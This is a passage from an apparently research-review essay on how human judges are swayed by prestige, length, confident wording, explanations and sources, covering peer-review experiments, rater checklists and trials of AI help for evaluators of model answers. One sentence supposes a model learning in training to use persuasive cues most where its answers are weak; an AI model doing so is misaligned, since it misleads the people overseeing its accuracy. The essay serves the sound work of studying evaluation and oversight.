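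Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under their original authors' names for comparison, so unreliable reviewing could have produced much the same result. These journals rejected 80% of submissions. If each of the nine articles had an 80% chance of rejection, the chance of at least eight rejections would be 44%. But the articles had already been published, so they were probably better than the average submission. At NeurIPS, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, and at that rate the chance of at least eight rejections would be only 2%. Reviewers may also have found the work less novel two years later, though its age can't explain complaints about its methods.

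*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's prominence changes how reviewers judge the same paper. Two of the researchers had written a finance paper together: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. The main comparison uses 313 reports from people who had agreed to review the paper before seeing any name.

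| | Novice named | No name | Laureate named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 101 | 110 | 102 |
| Recommended rejection | 65.4% | 48.2% | 22.6% |
| Recommended acceptance or minor revision | 9.9% | 23.6% | 58.8% |

Averaged across the two versions that showed a name, reviewers were right 56% of the time if the paper deserved to go forward and 44% of the time if it deserved rejection. Compared with reviewers who saw no name, those who saw the laureate's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, and those who saw the novice's name were less likely to agree.

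Names also affected who was willing to review. When the invitation named an author, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review the laureate's paper and 28.5% agreed to review the novice's. Reviewers who agreed to review the paper knowing it was the novice's were more lenient. When they were included, the novice's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but the laureate's advantage remained.

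The experiment used only one paper and a very famous economist, so the effect of ordinary seniority is probably smaller. The two names may also have suggested different national or ethnic backgrounds, and the design can't separate reactions to background from reactions to fame.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 submissions to a computer-science conference. They randomly chose which reviewers could see the authors' names and affiliations, and gave nearly every paper two reviewers who could and two who couldn't. They then compared papers that the blinded reviewers had rated equally good, to estimate how much an author's status changed the odds of a positive review from someone who could see it.

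A famous author, meaning one with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference, multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.63. An author from a top-50 university multiplied them by 1.58, and one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. For a paper with a 25% chance of a positive review, the first two would each raise that chance to about 35% and the third to 41%. The laureate's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" by 3.2 compared with no name.

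*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) argues that this test can too often find a bias that doesn't exist, for example when the measure of a paper's quality contains errors. Here the measure came from two blinded reviewers, whose scores correlated at only 0.38. By the Spearman-Brown formula, their average had a reliability of about 0.55. If famous authors really did write better papers, the blinded scores would account for only about 55% of their lead, and roughly the other 45% would be wrongly attributed to their names. Reviewers also bid on papers, so those who could see the names may have chosen differently from those who couldn't.

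Giving every reviewer the same manuscript avoids the problem of measuring quality. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which Okike and colleagues sent reviewers for an orthopaedics journal an invented study attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The 119 reviewers who finished judged it significantly more favourably if they could see those names. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, reviewers who knew the authors' identities favoured papers with more senior co-authors.

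The evidence that an institution's prestige affects ratings is weaker. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract from a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one abroad (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*). Any average difference in ratings was probably smaller than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Of 36 comparisons within disciplines, two were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the lower-status university. In an earlier experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank found that hiding authors' names had no significant effect for authors at either the top or the bottom institutions.

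These results are compatible with a large effect for individual fame. A university employs researchers of very different ability, so its name is a weaker signal than a laureate's. The scientists in the survey also read only abstracts and had nothing at stake, which may have made them pay less attention to affiliations. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues concluded in *Bias in peer review* (2013) that weaknesses in the research left the extent of many supposed biases unclear. Since then, the experiments with a single manuscript have greatly strengthened the evidence that famous names have an effect, but the effect of an ordinary affiliation is still uncertain.

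Replacing people with AI may not remove prestige bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025) had language models play editors and reviewers and randomly varied the authors' identities. The models were more likely to reject the same paper when it was attributed to a low-prestige institution.

### Length and confidence in model answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length of a chatbot's answer and how sure it sounds affect people's judgments of whether it is correct. The 301 participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects, each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions came from an academic multiple-choice test and others from a trivia collection. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

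In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates of the probability that an answer was correct ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, did so 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

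The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. The model first said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers without an explanation least. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked pairs correctly 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

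Wording had a strong effect for every model. People thought an answer was most likely to be correct when it included "I am sure", less likely with "I am somewhat sure", and least likely with "I am not sure", even though these phrases were varied independently of whether the answer was right. But the explanations could also differ in their reasoning. In one physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure version argued that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible, so readers might have doubted it because of its poor reasoning. The versions with no explanation are a cleaner test because they differed only in how sure the model said it was.

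Wording that expressed confidence or doubt became useful when it matched the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two matched, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. People then distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because a non-expert who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which other option is correct.

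### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no style factual questions each, along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web themselves.

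Participants then gave their own answers. If we count agreeing with Theta as accepting its answer, the results are as follows.

| Theta's answer included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Accuracy was low because of the questions chosen. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

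Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether correct or wrong. False rejections fell from 33% to 22%, while false acceptances rose from 78% to 83%. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but raters whose task was to catch wrong answers would have caught fewer of them. At these rates, explanations would improve overall accuracy unless more than about 70% of Theta's answers were wrong.

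Sources helped more, reducing false acceptances by ten points when there was no explanation and by six when there was one. They also made participants more confident in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when sources were available but unopened. Most still accepted the wrong answer after opening a source. Participants chose when to open sources, so careful readers may account for part of the difference between the two rates.

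The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite an evaluation that found commercial AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made unsupported statements. Readers who trust an answer because it has links, without opening them, won't catch either problem.

Participants were more sceptical of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 70% of them, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so some of the difference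 may come from the questions.

### Why cues persuade, and when they are evidence

One proposed mechanism is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a text. On this account, people mistake the ease of reading a statement for a sign that it is true, and the effort of reading a clumsy one can feel like doubt. Feld and colleagues describe a study in which undergraduates found improved versions of scientific abstracts more readable and felt more confident in their understanding. The students also understood these versions better, so at least some of that confidence was justified.

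Processing fluency could explain the results on language editing but can't easily explain those on length. Padding makes a review slower and more tedious to read, yet the padded reviews got higher scores. Evaluators may have taken length as a sign of effort or thoroughness. For famous names, Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a judge's good impression of one thing carries over to things they haven't assessed. None of these experiments measured the mental process directly, so they don't show exactly why these cues affect scores.

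It can be reasonable to use cues such as fluency, length and prestige. Someone who understands a subject is more likely to explain it clearly, and an economist with a long record of sound work is more likely to produce another sound paper. *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* discusses the possibility that institutional prestige is valid evidence because stronger researchers work at more prestigious places. Length can also be informative. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which accepted articles with longer reviews later received more citations.

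Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a cue should count:

odds that an answer is right, given the cue = odds before seeing the cue × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong).

The last fraction compares how often right and wrong answers have the cue. Suppose half of all answers are right, and 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones are well written. The fraction is then 3, so good writing is useful evidence. It raises the odds that an answer is right from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability from 50% to 75%.

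Suppose a language model writes all the answers, half of them are right, and 99% of both the right and the wrong answers are well written. The quality of the writing is then no guide to correctness. A rater who learned from human authors that good writing triples the odds of being right would still give a well-written answer a 75% chance of being correct. This may be one reason why laypeople accepted so many of GPT-3's poor medical answers. Well-written answers can even be less likely to be right than badly written ones, if a model learns in training to use persuasive cues most where its answers are weak.

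Confident wording is also a useful cue only when it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am sure" was about equally common with both, so readers should have ignored it. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, "I am sure" was more common with right answers, and readers were justified in using it.

When several people use the same informative cue, anyone combining their judgments may count it more than once. Suppose an author's record doubles the odds that a paper is sound, and three reviewers each include this in their verdicts. An editor who treats the verdicts as independent will multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 when the record justifies only doubling them. The shared cue also makes the reviewers agree more often. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports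 that hiding authors' names reduced prestige bias less than one might hope, and that reviewers disagreed more, so some of their earlier agreement may have come from the names.

A developer can estimate the value of a cue from a sample of answers with gold labels. In the experiment with Theta, none of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, while three of the 12 for wrong answers did. A contradiction was therefore strong evidence of an error, but a consistent explanation was only weak evidence of correctness, because all of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones had one. A consistent explanation multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1 / 0.75, or 1.33, which would raise a probability of 50% to 57%. Twelve explanations of each kind are too few for a precise estimate, but participants accepted 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

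## Trials of checklists, training and novice reviewers

With a checklist of what to look for, someone with little expertise might be able to do part of an expert's job. Medical journals have tested this idea in a series of trials, and in some they also trained or mentored reviewers. Machine-learning conferences have experimented with student reviewers and automated advice.

### First-time reviewers with a guided checklist

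Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each assessed one manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool that covers nine common shortcomings. Eight are gaps in reporting items from CONSORT, the standard list of what a trial report should contain, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what harms they suffered. The ninth is a switched primary outcome, meaning the main outcome in the manuscript differs from the one the researchers registered.

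COBPeer splits each CONSORT item into bullet points. For each point, the user answers yes or no to whether the manuscript gives that information, and the tool produces a report of what is missing. For the ninth item, the user compares the manuscript with the trial's public registration. Users first practised on extracts from published trials, with feedback on each one, and then had up to 30 minutes for the manuscript.

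Chauvin and colleagues compared the results with the reviews that journals had already collected for the same manuscripts, from an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript. They counted an item as flagged by the usual process if any of those reviewers had raised a concern about it. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews supplied the gold labels. In the table, sensitivity is the share of inadequate items that a process flagged, and specificity is the share of adequate items that it did not flag.

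| | Novice with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: sensitivity | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Switched outcome: sensitivity | 61% | 11% |
| Switched outcome: specificity | 77% | 98% |
| Accuracy over all nine items | 71% | 56% |

The experts classed 421 of the 1,071 items as inadequate. Marking every item adequate without reading it would therefore have been right 61% of the time, more often than the journals' reviewers were. Those reviewers flagged 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so their comments didn't help identify which items were inadequate. They had a whole paper to judge and weren't told to work through these nine items, so this isn't a fair test of their ability, but it does show how little of this kind of checking reviewers do unprompted.

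The novices caught most of the gaps but also raised many false alarms. They flagged an average of five items per manuscript, two of which the experts considered adequate. The tool's scoring rule probably contributed to the false alarms, because one missing bullet point made an item incomplete. If an item has five bullet points and a user wrongly marks each as missing 10% of the time, a complete item will pass only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The experts also used a looser standard, marking an item as incomplete only if the gap would hinder a systematic review. The novices' verdicts on harms were almost worthless, because they flagged 44 of the 48 manuscripts that the experts thought adequate. They had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 95% on whether the manuscript gave the trial's registration, which is quick to check.

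Switched outcomes are the closest of the nine to a factual error, since finding one means comparing a statement with an outside record. The novices found 22 of the 36 switches and the usual reviewers found four, but the novices also reported 19 that the experts didn't recognise. The novices judged 86 of the 119 manuscripts correctly and the usual reviewers 85, while assuming that no trial had switched its outcome would have been correct for 83. The tool barely improved accuracy, but it would help a journal that wants to find switches and can check the false alarms.

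Almost nine in ten of the novices were physicians, and two-thirds had some training in appraising trials, so they knew far more about the subject than a typical lay rater. They also knew that they were in a study and had only one task. No novices worked without COBPeer and no senior reviewers worked with it, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from being told to check nine things.

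### Suggestions, reminders and added experts

Other trials help answer that, because they gave reviewers a list without the guidance. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, randomly divided manuscripts at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* into four groups. One group had only the usual two clinical reviewers. For the other three, the journal sent those reviewers a reporting guideline, added a statistical reviewer, or did both. Two evaluators who didn't know the group assignments scored each manuscript before and after review on a scale from 36 to 180.

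Final papers improved by 5.5 points more with a statistician than without one. Sending the guideline added only 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.1). The letter enclosed one guideline and listed some alternatives, but nobody asked the reviewers whether they had used any of them.

*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) combined the two ideas at the same journal. One senior statistician checked each manuscript against the relevant guideline and asked for whatever was missing, making 13.5 suggestions on average. Reading a paper took him about 28 minutes and writing the review 41. Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers that received this extra review, compared with 20% of the others. But on the trial's main measure, a five-point quality score, the gain was 0.25 points and not statistically significant (−0.05 to 0.54). Authors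 were also less willing to follow the statistician's suggestions than those of the ordinary reviewers, perhaps because a missing sample-size calculation is hard to supply once a study is over.

This trial can't show that a checklist replaces expertise, because an expert was using it. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found no clear effect of checklists across 152 manuscripts. That total matches 60 manuscripts from the 2007 trial plus 92 from the 2011 trial. Half the reviewers in the 2007 trial received a guideline they could ignore, while a statistician in the 2011 trial worked through a guideline item by item, so the pooled result is little evidence about either intervention.

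*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of a simple reminder. In two trials at medical journals, reviewers of half the manuscripts got an extra email that listed and briefly described ten important, often neglected reporting items and asked them to check for these. The researchers then counted how many of the ten items each published article reported adequately.

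| | Reminder | No reminder | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 trial reports | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| 178 trial protocols | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

An emailed reminder may fail because the reviewer doesn't open it, doesn't want another unpaid task, or knows no more about reporting guidelines than the authors do. A reviewer told to "check that the randomisation is adequately described" also has to know what an adequate description contains. COBPeer explains this, requires an answer to every point before the user can move on, and turns the answers into a report. Users also practise first and have no other work to do at the same time.

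The two studies also differ in that Chauvin and colleagues counted what the judges noticed, while Speich and colleagues counted what was published, which depends on authors and editors too. Suppose that reviewers normally spot 20% of missing items, as in the COBPeer study, and that authors fix 60% of those. If the reminder had doubled detection to 40%, completeness would have risen by about five percentage points in the trial reports and seven in the protocols. The first gain is within the trial's margin of error and the second is slightly outside it. Raising detection to 86%, the level that COBPeer's users reached, would have improved the trial reports by about 15 points, which the results clearly exclude. So the reminder may have made reviewers a little more observant, but it didn't help them nearly as much as the tool did.

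Even giving reviewers the relevant fact may not be enough. Speich and colleagues cite a trial by Jones and colleagues in which journals sent reviewers the registered primary outcome of the trial they were reviewing. Published articles matched their registrations no more often as a result. Speich and colleagues recommend hiring expert reviewers to check reporting instead, and describe the benefit in two earlier trials as strong. That description seems generous, since the 2011 trial's main result was inconclusive and the other trial, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had only 24 manuscripts.

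### What training changed, and for how long

The BMJ experiment with nine planted major errors per paper was also a trial of training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package with much the same content, or no training. All reviewed one paper at the start, a second paper two to three months after the training, and a third about six months after that.

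| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained ones. By the third paper the differences were smaller and no longer significant after adjustment for reviewers' earlier scores and for multiple comparisons. Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved by more than the trained ones, who also found slightly more errors than before. The third paper may have had easier errors, or the untrained reviewers may have learned from the first two.

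A later review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, is a little more favourable to training. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* combines the two trained groups and reports that they found an average of 3.25 errors, compared with 2.7 for the untrained group. These figures are consistent with the results for the third paper, and they mean that the trained reviewers still missed almost two-thirds of the errors. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.20 to 0.90 errors, so some benefit probably did last, but Cochrane has low confidence in this estimate. Across its ten trials, the review found that training may have little or no effect on review quality.

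One clear effect lasted to the third paper, where 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. The gap was almost the same on the second paper. Rejection was always the right answer because every paper was seriously flawed, so the trial can't show whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher. A developer who trains raters only on wrong answers would have the same problem. A test needs both right and wrong answers to measure how often raters reject right ones and accept wrong ones.

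Reviewers expected more from the training than it delivered. About four in five participants in each form of training thought their reviews would improve, so raters' own opinion of a course is a poor way to evaluate it. Regular practice might work better than a single day of training, as it may have for the fact-checkers in the Gemini study.

### Novices chosen by their work

A journal can also look for people who already review well. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, tried this for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. They invited master's and junior doctoral students, mostly from five top American universities, to review one of 19 unpublished papers. Of the 187 students who received a paper, 134 sent in a review. The papers' authors, the research team and an outside expert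 judged the reviews. The 52 students whose reviews impressed everyone who read them joined the conference as reviewers.

Those 52 reviewers then had a senior researcher to consult, examples of good practice and extra reminders. Many of their first drafts discussed the authors instead of the paper, so the team asked them to fix this. Mentoring the whole group took about half the work of one senior reviewer's normal job.

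The conference's senior reviewers, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, rated each review from 1 ("failed to meet expectations") to 3 ("exceeded expectations"). The novices averaged 2.26 and the other reviewers 2.08. Reviewers from the novices' five universities who had joined by the usual routes averaged 2.11, so the universities' quality doesn't explain the difference. The novices scored higher despite rating their own expertise lower than the others did.

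The novices also had advantages besides selection and mentoring. They reviewed three papers each on average, compared with 5.4 for the other reviewers, and their papers matched their interests better. Their reviews were about two-thirds longer, and the padding experiment at NeurIPS showed that length alone can raise a review's rating. The ratings therefore don't prove that the novices found more errors.

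Stelmakh and colleagues mentored all the students they selected and didn't add any unselected students to the conference for comparison, so their design can't separate the effect of mentoring from that of selection. A rough calculation suggests that selection alone could explain the result. The best 39% of 134 students on one trial review would score about one standard deviation above the average on that review. At the conference, the gap between the selected students and the usual reviewers was about a third of a standard deviation. If the students as a whole would have matched the usual reviewers, a correlation of about a third between the quality of one review and the next would produce the whole gap without any mentoring.

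A trial of mentoring alone supports the same conclusion. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers at an emergency-medicine journal to discuss each of their first three reviews with an experienced colleague, or to receive only the standard written guidance. The 24 mentored reviewers did no better afterwards than the 22 others. The trial was small enough to have missed a modest benefit, and the ICML mentors did correct specific faults that would otherwise have counted against the novices. Still, the evidence is better for selection than for mentoring.

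The students' credentials would not have identified the good reviewers. Of those who completed the trial review, 36% had reviewed before and 72% had published, compared with 37% and 77% of the 52 chosen. Only 12% of the chosen students met the conference's normal requirements for volunteers. For a developer hiring raters, these results favour testing candidates on real answers with gold labels over filtering them by degrees or years of experience. But these students already worked in machine learning, and no selection test can find a skilled judge of cardiology answers among candidates who know no cardiology.

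### AI advice on how to write a review

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested automated feedback for reviewers at another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2025. They randomly assigned about half of its 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could point out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

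Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, reviewers updated 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 updated reviews with their originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. That sample included only reviews where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, and updated reviews were typically about 80 words longer, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of the effect on an average review.

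The trial measured whether reviews became clearer and more informative, but it had no gold labels for whether the criticisms were right. The conference accepted slightly more papers in the feedback group (32.3% against 30.8% in the control group), but the difference wasn't significant. Reviewers who received feedback were slightly more likely to edit at least one score during the review period (8.1% against 7.5%), but the average change in scores didn't differ significantly.

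The system occasionally corrected a factual mistake. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, the system cited a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Such corrections were rare because Thakkar and colleagues had told the system to raise a misunderstanding only when it was certain and could quote the passage that settled it. Nearly all its advice was to be more specific, which can make a mistaken objection more persuasive without making it any more accurate.

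### Single claims and expert rubrics

Developers have two methods similar to a checklist for evaluating model answers. One is to split an answer into individual claims. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. A rater has to judge every statement, much as COBPeer's user has to answer every bullet point, and so can't pass an answer on a general impression.

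Splitting an answer into claims makes errors harder to overlook but gives raters more chances to reject something correct. Suppose an answer contains 20 correct claims and a rater independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so a rule that fails an answer for any rejected claim would fail almost two-thirds of fully correct answers. Reporting the share of supported claims avoids this but gives every claim the same weight, so an answer about bladder cancer with 19 correct background facts and one wrong dose would score 95%.

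Raters who check an answer one fact at a time can also miss errors in its reasoning. For example, an answer might correctly state that a drug is standard for bladder cancer, that it can damage the kidneys and that the patient has kidney disease, but still be wrong to recommend the drug. A rater may approve all three facts without judging whether the recommendation follows from them.

A rubric, a list of criteria that experts write for a particular question, is also similar to a checklist. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a language model decides whether an answer meets it. Because the physicians supply their knowledge in advance, whoever applies the rubric needs less of it. For example, checking whether an answer tells a patient to call an ambulance is much easier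 than deciding whether it should.

COBPeer's results suggest that novices' accuracy depends on how much judgment an item requires. They were accurate on trial registration, a simple item, but almost useless on harms, where they had to decide whether a description was complete. A criterion such as "explains the main side effects" requires the same kind of decision, whereas "mentions kidney damage" does not. Writing such narrow criteria takes expert time for every new question, and two physicians may disagree about which criteria matter.

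Checking a text against CONSORT or a rubric of required points does not establish whether its statements are true. A manuscript satisfies the CONSORT item on randomisation by describing a proper procedure, even if the researchers never followed it, and a chatbot's answer can contain every point a physician required and still include an invented dose. A rubric can include deductions for false statements that its writer foresaw, but someone still has to check the answer's other claims.

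## Tests of AI help for human judges

An AI model may help a rater judge whether a drug dose is correct, which a checklist can't do. Because the model can also be wrong, people using it will judge more accurately than the model alone only if they catch some of its mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct verdicts. In the Gemini study, quotations from sources helped fact-checkers, but the AI's verdicts led them to repeat its errors. Other researchers have tried conversations with a model, advice on what to research, and debates between two AIs.

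### Conversations with a model

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult questions and let them discuss each one with a language model. Some questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. Participants had only five minutes for each of these, too little time to read the story. On both tests, people talking to the model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that techniques such as cross-examining the model had helped.

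*Confirmation bias* offers a less encouraging explanation, based on a reanalysis of the transcripts: people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On the MMLU questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model produced the same pattern.

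A person who answers the questions she knows and defers to a model on the rest can outscore both the model and herself working alone, without finding a flaw in anything the model wrote. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others, and the model gets 65% right whether or not she knows the answer. Alone, she scores 55%. With the model, she scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%. Her 14-point lead over the model is the share of questions she knows times the model's error rate on those questions (0.40 × 0.35). If a better model gets 95% of those questions right, her lead shrinks to two points.

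The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers even if questioning the model helped. The strategy also doesn't explain the QuALITY result, because people couldn't already know the answers to questions about an unfamiliar story. Conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy on those questions.

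### A helper that is right three times out of four

*Confirmation bias* also reports an experiment on questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. All 192 participants, recruited through Prolific, answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly beforehand, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

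Participants first answered alone, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The instructions included techniques from Bowman's study, such as asking for specific facts first and asking the model about each option in a new conversation. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. When the model was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 72 of 192 cases (38%), below the 50% expected from guessing. Calculating from the overall score, they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right.

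Even those 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 happened to support the correct answer during the conversation, and in another 12 the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, had looked it up elsewhere or seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the cases where the model had been wrong, participants worked out the right answer by questioning the model, either drawing out contradictions or piecing the answer together from what it told them. A model that makes consistent mistakes would be harder to catch this way.

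Participants who had read arguments for both answers scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The researchers found no significant benefit in the analyses they had planned in advance. In an additional analysis, they found that participants who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong, with no matching loss on the others. These participants also moved less towards the model's answer in general. For someone who started with 50% confidence in that answer, the average shift would have raised it to about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. Because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

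### Twenty minutes of research on each question

The participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes per question and had no outside sources. For a second experiment, the researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. The researchers warned them that the model was right most of the time but not always. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

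Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each word and rated this a high priority.

After about 16 hours of research per person, the group with this advice was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. Neither did better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without checking them. The advice may have been too weak to help. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

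Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI output and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with four to six in the other groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This fits the idea that seeing GPT-4's answer moved people's scores closer to GPT-4's own, helping weaker participants and holding back stronger ones. But people weren't randomly assigned to this group, and an average from ten people is very uncertain.

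### How checking can strengthen a mistake

The freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants often wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

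In a single case, a judge can reasonably change their confidence more after finding a contradiction than after finding none. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. Finding none should then multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.97 / 0.70, or about 1.4, while finding one should divide those odds by ten.

Over many wrong answers, though, the large drops should outweigh the small rises. The researchers measured confidence in log odds, the logarithm of the odds a person gives an answer. In this example, the average change for wrong answers would be

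0.70 × ln(0.97 / 0.70) + 0.30 × ln(0.03 / 0.30) = −0.46,

which is equivalent to cutting the odds by more than a third. The average change is never positive for someone who correctly judges how likely each finding is. The freelancers' average rose, so they either missed contradictions that they should have found or gave too much weight to finding none. The result rests on 12 wrong answers, however, and a few misleading web pages could have contributed much of the rise.

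The last 39 freelancers could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in the wrong answers still increased.

### Sending people the questions an AI finds hard

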